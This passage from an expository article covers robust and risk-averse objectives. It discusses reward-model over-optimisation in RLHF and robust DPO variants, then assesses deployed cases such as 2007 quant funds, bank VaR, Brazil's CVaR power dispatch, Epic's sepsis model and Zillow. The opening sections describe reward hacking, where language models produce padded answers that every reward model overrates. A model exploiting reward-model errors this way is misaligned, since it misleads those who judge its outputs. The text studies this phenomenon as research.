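Both studies used models, not people, to judge the final answers. Coste and colleagues used the gold model that had also supplied the training labels. Eisenstein and colleagues tested the reward models against held-out human judgements, but used other models to score the trained language models' answers. They measured less over-optimisation when the judge was a larger reward model trained on the same human preferences than when it was PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those preferences. The larger reward model had probably learned some of the same errors as the smaller ones.

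### What agreement between models can't show

More recent work explains how little extra models can add when their errors are correlated. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from the variance of the error in the mean score of $J$ models,

$$v=\sigma^2\Big(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\Big),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the error variance of each model and $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. With $\rho=0.5$, five models reduce the variance by 40 per cent, and no number of models can reduce it by more than half. In one of their tests, four models were worth about 1.5 independent ones. That figure may be too low, because they measured errors against another learned judge, and the judge's own mistakes look like errors shared by the whole ensemble.

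Choosing among more answers can cancel the benefit of averaging reward models. If errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the score of the top-scoring answer among $K$ overstates its quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$ on average, apart from any constant error for the prompt. With $\sigma=1$, this bound is 2.6 for one model choosing among 32 answers. For an average of five models with $\rho=0.5$, it rises from 2.0 with 32 answers to 3.4 with 12,500.

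Afrin and Shihab also prove that an error common to all models can't be detected from their scores. The padded answer, with three scores of 6, might have a true quality of 6 and no error, or a true quality of 1 and an error of 5 in every model. Both possibilities produce the same scores, so deciding between them requires outside information, such as a customer's opinion.

Their best test of the rules used school mathematics problems, whose final answers a program can check. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 problems, and five reward models scored them. Choosing by the mean score gave a correct solution for 12 problems, while choosing by the minimum score or with a penalty on uncertainty gave one for 13. The best single reward model gave 9, and a perfect judge would have given 44. A difference of one problem is no evidence that caution helps. Using five reward models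 improved accuracy by 2.8 percentage points over the average single model, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.3 to 5.8. Only 3 per cent of the language model's solutions were correct, so these results might not carry over to a stronger one.

If disagreement is an unreliable warning, better reward models may help more than a better decision rule. *RewardUQ* (2026) compared common methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty and found that the model's size and starting point affected accuracy and calibration most. Most earlier studies had started from general pretrained models, and the paper suggests that many would have done better starting from models already tuned to predict rewards.

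Another option is to penalise unfamiliar answers directly. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalises an answer more the further its internal features are from those typical of the language model before reinforcement learning. A heavily padded answer could then lose reward even if every reward model scored it highly. But an unusually good answer may be just as unfamiliar, so this penalty could also discourage real improvements.

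### Robust preference optimisation

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$, it minimises

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_0(y^+|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_0(y^-|x)}\Big),$$

where $\pi$ is the new model, $\pi_0$ is the original and $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$. Robust versions minimise the worst average of this loss over a set of distributions, and they differ in what the opponent may change.

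*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses a total variation set to guard against a shift in prompts. Suppose 90 per cent of the firm's prompts are in English, with an average loss of 0.3, and 10 per cent are in Welsh, with an average loss of 0.7. If the opponent can move 20 per cent of the total probability between the languages, it can raise the Welsh share to 30 per cent and the overall average loss from 0.34 to 0.42. Training then gives more weight to Welsh prompts.

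*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) instead lets the opponent change only the preference labels, on the grounds that human preferences are inherently noisy and more data won't settle them. If the model is flexible enough to treat every pair separately, the worst case is the allowed preference rate closest to 50 per cent, because the lowest attainable loss is greatest when people are evenly split. For example, if 80 per cent of people prefer an answer and the opponent may change this by 10 points, the model trains towards 70 per cent. At $\beta=1$, training then multiplies the odds of the preferred answer over the other by 2.3 instead of 4. If annotators favour a padded answer 70 per cent of the time when they should favour it only 30 per cent of the time, an allowance of 20 points or more means training favours neither answer, which limits the harm but doesn't teach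 the model to avoid padding.

Group robust preference optimisation applies group DRO to groups of annotators. In the same simple setting, if most of one group prefers short answers and most of another prefers long ones, the result is again indifference, whatever the size of each group. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) is designed for changes in preferences and criticises the group method for not being tested under such a change. *TPO* (2026) combines three kinds of shift by letting the opponent change the weights on groups, the prompts within each group and the preference labels.

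None of these changes represents the shift that optimisation causes, because the model can start to produce answers that appear in no recorded comparison. Removing the separate reward model doesn't remove this problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and similar methods also over-optimise. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence from the original model, win rates followed

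$$d\,(a-b\log d),$$

which peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and then falls. GPT-4, not a panel of people, decided which answers won. Correcting for answer length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

A developer may also need to discount mistaken labels, as in robust statistics, while preparing for prompts harder than those in training. In *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026) built a training procedure that can handle these two problems differently, and tested it on image and reward-modelling tasks. Well-chosen combinations of methods often beat the best single method, but the best combination depended on the task, the performance measure and the validation data. A developer who uses comparisons of ordinary answers to choose a combination could therefore pick the wrong one for the answers that optimisation produces.

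## Evidence from deployed systems

Most of the evidence so far comes from worked examples, simulations and tests on stored data. A failure in a deployed system would be more persuasive, but only if it met three conditions.

- *Operation*: the system was making or guiding real decisions when the loss occurred.
- *Objective*: public documents describe its objective or decision rule as risk-averse or robust.
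- *Cause*: the evidence traces the loss to a distribution shift, and not to a bug or a bad forecast of the average.

If nobody outside a company knows its system's objective, a failure may show that conditions changed, but it is not evidence about risk aversion. The test of cause excludes failures caused by bad forecasts of the average, because these can hurt any decision-maker, cautious or not. None of the five cases below passes all three tests.

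| Case | Operation | Objective | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative funds, August 2007 | Yes | Unknown | Probably a shift |
| Banks' value-at-risk limits, 2007–08 | Yes | Partly: a limit, not an objective | Mostly a shift in volatility |
| Brazil's power dispatch, 2021 | Yes | Yes, CVaR | Not established; forecasts of average inflow were too high |
| Epic sepsis model | Yes | No, ordinary prediction | Not established |
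| Zillow's home-buying programme | Yes | Unknown | Probably a bad forecast of average prices |

### Quantitative funds in August 2007

In early August 2007, several hedge funds that picked shares with computer models lost between 5 and 30 per cent. They had offset bets on some shares with bets against others, so a general fall in the market shouldn't have hurt them much. Without access to the funds' positions, Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy of the same type in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2007). Each day it bought the shares that had done worse than average the day before and bet against those that had done better.

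The simulated strategy lost 1.16 per cent on Tuesday 7 August, 2.83 per cent on Wednesday and 2.86 per cent on Thursday. The three-day loss of 6.85 per cent was 7.6 standard deviations, based on the strategy's volatility in 2006. On Friday it gained 5.92 per cent, which left it down 0.43 per cent for the week. These figures assume two dollars of positions for each dollar of capital. With eight dollars of positions, which some firms could hold, the three-day loss would have been 27 per cent.

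Khandani and Lo think that one or more large funds had to sell quickly, perhaps to meet a lender's demand for cash. This moved prices against every fund with similar holdings. Some of those funds then cut their positions, which deepened the losses and made them miss part of Friday's recovery. In a second paper, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2008) used records of individual trades and found signs that the selling had begun in July and that traders who normally absorb such sales withdrew capital from 8 August.

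The simulated strategy shows how a variance penalty could have encouraged the borrowing. Between 2000 and 2006, its average daily return fell from 0.44 to 0.15 per cent, and its standard deviation fell from 1.68 to 0.52 per cent. Under the earlier formula for one risky holding, the best mean-variance position would have grown to about 3.6 times its 2000 size, despite the lower return. Khandani and Lo warn that volatility is an inadequate measure of risk for such strategies. In normal times the strategies themselves dampen price movements, and managers can then use the low volatility to justify more borrowing.

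Reweighting past data might not have helped either, because the simulated strategy's history contained no comparable episode. The strategy showed no sign of stress in August 1998, when a similar wave of forced selling hit funds that traded bonds.

The rapid recovery is evidence of a temporary shift rather than a lasting error in forecasts of average returns, though Khandani and Lo call their explanation tentative. Because the funds kept their strategies secret, we can't determine from the losses alone which funds may have used a mean-variance objective and which may have used simple limits on borrowing.

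### Banks' limits on daily losses

Banks' risk models have a better public record. Banks use value-at-risk (VaR) to manage trading risk and calculate the capital that regulators require. Losses should exceed the one-day, 99 per cent VaR on only 1 per cent of trading days. A limit on VaR resembles a chance constraint, so it is a risk-averse rule, but the bank may still be maximising expected profit within the limit.

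*An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) compares the daily VaR of five large US banks with their trading results. Before June 2007, losses almost never exceeded VaR. During the crisis that followed, they exceeded it on 2.7 to 4 per cent of days at three banks, 5 per cent at another and 10 per cent at the fifth. Ten per cent is 25 days in a year of 250 trading days, and a correct model would give two or three.

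If daily results were normally distributed around zero, rates of 2.7 to 4 per cent would mean that the true standard deviation was 21 to 33 per cent higher than the banks' models implied, and a rate of 10 per cent would mean 82 per cent higher. Real results have fatter tails, so these figures are only a rough guide to the size of the shift.

Three of the five banks used *historical simulation*, which applies past market movements to the bank's current holdings and takes the loss at the chosen percentile. The banks' data covered about three years on average. With 750 days of data, the 1 per cent VaR is the loss on roughly the eighth-worst day, so it can take several new bad days to change it much. At the three banks with fewer exceedances, VaR rose to more than twice its earlier level on average, but too slowly.

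O'Brien and Szerszen also tried a GARCH model, which updates its estimate of volatility every day. It still had too many exceedances during the crisis, but they were fewer than those of the banks' own models and did not cluster. Much of the problem was therefore that the banks' models updated their volatility estimates too slowly. A bank using CVaR or a variance penalty would have been misled by slow estimates too. The GARCH model, however, overreacted to large losses on single days.

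Other banks reported similar trouble. *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season* gives figures for the third quarter of 2007:

| Bank | VaR level | Reported exceedances | Expected in a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | 99% | 16 | 0.6 |
| Credit Suisse | 99% | 7 | 0.6 |
| Bear Stearns | 95% | 10 | 3 |
| Goldman Sachs | 95% | 5 | 3 |

Goldman Sachs's five exceedances are weak evidence that its model was faulty, because a correct model would produce at least that many in about 20% of quarters. UBS's 16 exceedances were its first since 1998. Credit Suisse said it would allow for higher correlations between assets, which suggests that the correlation of the noise had changed as well as its scale. UBS and Credit Suisse both had exceedances again in March 2020, during the pandemic, according to finews.asia's *Credit Suisse Wins Breather Over Risk Spike*.

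The banks come closer to passing all three tests than the funds do. They used VaR in practice, and the sharp rise in volatility explains much of VaR's failure. But average trading results also fell, so the shift was not purely one of noise.

The exceedances also do not show that risk limits made the banks worse off, since a bank without limits might have taken larger positions and lost more. A count of exceedances is a poor guide to how much a bank loses. Jorion puts UBS's 2007 losses on mortgage-backed securities at \$19 billion, but *Exceptions to the rule* reports that exceedances in general could not predict which banks would fail or get into difficulty.

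### CVaR in Brazil's power system

Brazil publishes the risk-averse objective that helps run its power system. Hydroelectric plants supply most of the country's electricity, so the operator must decide each month how much water to use and how much to save by burning fuel instead. In June 2026, a government committee kept the current CVaR settings for 2027, according to the Ministério de Minas e Energia's *CMSE define os parâmetros do nível de aversão ao risco*. If $C$ is the cost of running the system, the objective has the form

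$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}[C]+\lambda\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C),\qquad \alpha=0.15,\ \lambda=0.40.$$

The most expensive 15 per cent of scenarios count in both terms, which in effect multiplies their probabilities by $0.6+0.4/0.15$, or about 3.3. All other scenarios have their probabilities multiplied by 0.6, so the most expensive 15 per cent have 49 per cent of the total weight.

These settings date from January 2025, when the operator adopted a new model that represents hydroelectric plants individually. The previous settings were $\alpha=0.25$ and $\lambda=0.35$. Miguel (2025) reports that officials found them too permissive in the new model, and the ministry describes the new settings in the new model as equivalent to the old settings in the old one. The amount of caution therefore depends on the model as well as the settings, so an operator who replaces the model but keeps the settings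 can become less cautious without meaning to.

A 2013 resolution required risk aversion in the models used by Brazil's power sector, and engineers then built a CVaR version, according to minutes from CPAMP, the commission responsible for the sector's software. *Aplicação do CVaR no Planejamento da Operação do Sistema Interligado Nacional* describes the use of CVaR in its account of the 2021 drought, when inflows in some areas were the lowest on record. Brigatto, Street and colleagues (2024) report in *Assessing the Optimistic Bias in the Natural Inflow Forecasts* that the models were often too late in recommending fuel-burning plants during such droughts. In 2021, generation that operators ordered outside the models' recommendations cost more than 19 billion reais, or about \$3.8 billion.

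This looks like the failure we are searching for, but the forecasts of average inflow were also wrong. Brigatto and colleagues reran the official forecasting method for 2011 to 2024 and compared its forecasts with actual inflows. For the Southeast, forecasts made 24 months ahead were too high by an average of 6.73 gigawatts, about 8 per cent of national consumption. The method assumes that inflows return to a long-term average based on records since 1931, but inflows had been declining for a decade. Repeating the latest figure for the same calendar month would have cut the total two-year bias in the Southeast by about two thirds.

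CVaR can't reliably correct forecasts that overestimate inflow, because it only gives more weight to the driest scenarios from the same forecasting method. Suppose forecast inflow averages 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and costs fall in proportion to inflow. With the current CVaR settings, the operator plans as if average inflow were 88. In the Southeast, the 24-month forecasts exceeded actual inflows by more than 20 per cent, so a forecast of 100 corresponds to an actual inflow of less than 84. The operator would still expect too much water, though less than a risk-neutral operator, who would plan for 100.

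Brigatto and colleagues haven't isolated how much the bias affected operations, so the 2021 losses meet the criteria for operation and objective but not for cause.

Evidence that the current settings work is no stronger. The ministry points to a large fall in the charges consumers pay for measures such as generation the models did not recommend. That is encouraging, but year-to-year changes in rainfall, demand and available power plants could also explain the fall.

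Critics think the operator is now too cautious. *Debate on risk aversion in the electricity sector gains political pressure* (Freire, 2026) reports an estimate from industry groups that extra fuel-based generation could cost up to 5.4 billion reais, depending on the model chosen, and raise stored water by only about 2 per cent. Some of these groups represent large electricity users, who benefit from lower prices. A congressman also complained that small changes in rainfall forecasts cause disproportionate changes in price. That is plausible, because a scenario counts about 5.4 times as much once it enters the worst 15 per cent. But the cost of caution in an ordinary year doesn't show that the rule has failed, because the rule is meant to protect against unusually bad years.

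### A sepsis alarm and a house buyer

Two well-known machine-learning systems also performed badly in use. The Epic sepsis model warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests. The AUC is the chance that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

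*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the first version of Epic's sepsis model as a penalised regression with fixed coefficients. Such penalties can be equivalent to distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), as in the portfolio tests with Wasserstein sets. But without evidence that Epic chose its penalty to prepare for distribution shift, the model counts as ordinary prediction.

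The low scores don't establish a cause either, because the comparison is between different hospitals and studies, not the same hospital before and after a change. Patients, record-keeping and definitions of sepsis could all have differed.

The second version of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2022, is a tree ensemble trained on each hospital's own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. Performance still varied widely between institutions, and too few alerts were for patients who had sepsis. Local training may explain some of the improvement, but Epic also changed the type of model, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

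Zillow, a property website, ran a programme that bought homes to resell. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032, as Michigan Public (2021) reported when the company closed the programme. Zillow Group wrote down the value of its homes by about \$304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another \$240 million to \$265 million in the following quarter.

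Zillow said that it couldn't forecast prices well enough about six months ahead, according to ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*. The simplest explanation for overpaying for thousands of homes is that the forecasts were too high on average, but a shock that affected many homes at once could look the same. If the error on each home had a standard deviation of 10 per cent and the errors were independent, the average error over 9,680 homes would have a standard deviation of only 0.1 per cent. With a correlation of 0.1 between the errors, it would be 3.2 per cent. One bad quarter is therefore not enough to distinguish a biased forecast from correlated errors.

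Zillow's chief executive also said that continuing the programme would make earnings too volatile. This was a risk-averse reason to close it, but we can't infer from it how the company had set its offers. So neither the sepsis model nor Zillow's programme is evidence about how a risk-averse or robust objective performs after a distribution shift.

### Why the missing cases prove little

None of these cases involves a learned system that passes all three tests, so we can't conclude from them that risk-averse and robust objectives work in use, or that they don't fail.

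Risk-averse objectives may be rare in deployed systems, which would be one reason for finding few or none among documented failures. If one system in 50 had such an objective and these systems failed as often as any other, 20 well-documented failures would have a 67 per cent chance of including none of them.

Secrecy also limits the evidence. Brazil's settings are public because they affect everyone's electricity prices, and officials consult on them before each decision. But a company that trains a warehouse robot or a recommendation system can keep the system's objective secret even when its failure is public. An investigator might then learn that demand had changed but not whether the system had penalised variance.

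Retraining can also hide the cause of a failure. If a company notices rising losses and fits the model to newer data, performance may recover before anyone works out whether the original objective or the old data was to blame. Successful protection is hard to see too, because people have little reason to investigate a robust system that gets through a shift without large losses.

A systematic search of incident reports on robotics, logistics, recommendation systems and language models could show whether large, documented failures of this kind are common. Estimating a failure rate would also require a count of the systems that use these objectives.

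### Records that would reveal a failure

A company could find out much more from its own records. For each decision, it would need to log the model version, the objective and its settings, the inputs, the full forecast distribution (not just its average), the action and the outcome.

Suppose the courier firm forecasts that a trip will take $m$ minutes on average, with a standard deviation of $s$. For each actual time $Y$, it can calculate the standardised error $z=(Y-m)/s$. It can then use the averages of $z$ and $z^2$ to distinguish a bad forecast of the average trip time from a change in the noise.

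| Change after training | Average of $z$ | Average of $z^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| Standard deviation doubles | 0 | 4 |
| Average rises by one standard deviation | 1 | 2 |

The firm can detect a change in correlation by multiplying the standardised errors of two vans on the same day. The product averages zero if the vans' delays are independent and one if they always coincide.

These checks can detect a shift sooner than a count of extreme losses. If a bank's true exceedance rate doubled from 1 to 2 per cent, it would expect five exceedances in a year of 250 days. But a correct model has an 11 per cent chance of producing five or more, so the bank couldn't be confident that anything had changed. If results are normally distributed, the same doubling means the standard deviation rose by 13 per cent, which is about three times the typical error in estimating it from a year of data,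 so the change would be fairly clear.

Finding a shift doesn't show whether the risk-averse objective helped or hurt. The company also needs to know what an ordinary objective would have done under the same conditions, which it can sometimes estimate by replaying historical data. Rainfall doesn't depend on which power plants are running, so Brazil's operator could rerun the 2021 drought with several CVaR settings, with and without a correction for the biased forecasts. Portfolio backtests similarly assume that a fund's trades don't affect prices, but this assumption fails in episodes like August 2007, when the funds' own sales moved prices.

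Where replay isn't possible, a randomised trial is better. The courier firm could randomly assign each van a route planner trained with ERM or one trained with CVaR, using the same data and type of model. It would keep both planners unchanged during the trial, even if it retrained a third for the rest of the fleet. Any change in conditions would affect both groups of vans, so the difference between their results would estimate the effect of the objective. A chatbot developer could run the same kind of trial on two ways of combining reward models and ask people to rate the answers, whereas the laboratory tests of reward ensembles used other models as judges.

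The firm should decide before the trial what would count as failure. A CVaR planner's trips will probably be slower on average in calm conditions, which is an expected effect of its caution. The planner fails if, after the shift, the slowest tenth of its trips take longer than the ERM planner's slowest tenth. Only one trip in ten counts towards that comparison, so the trial would need far more trips than a comparison of averages would. It would also have to be running before the shift began.
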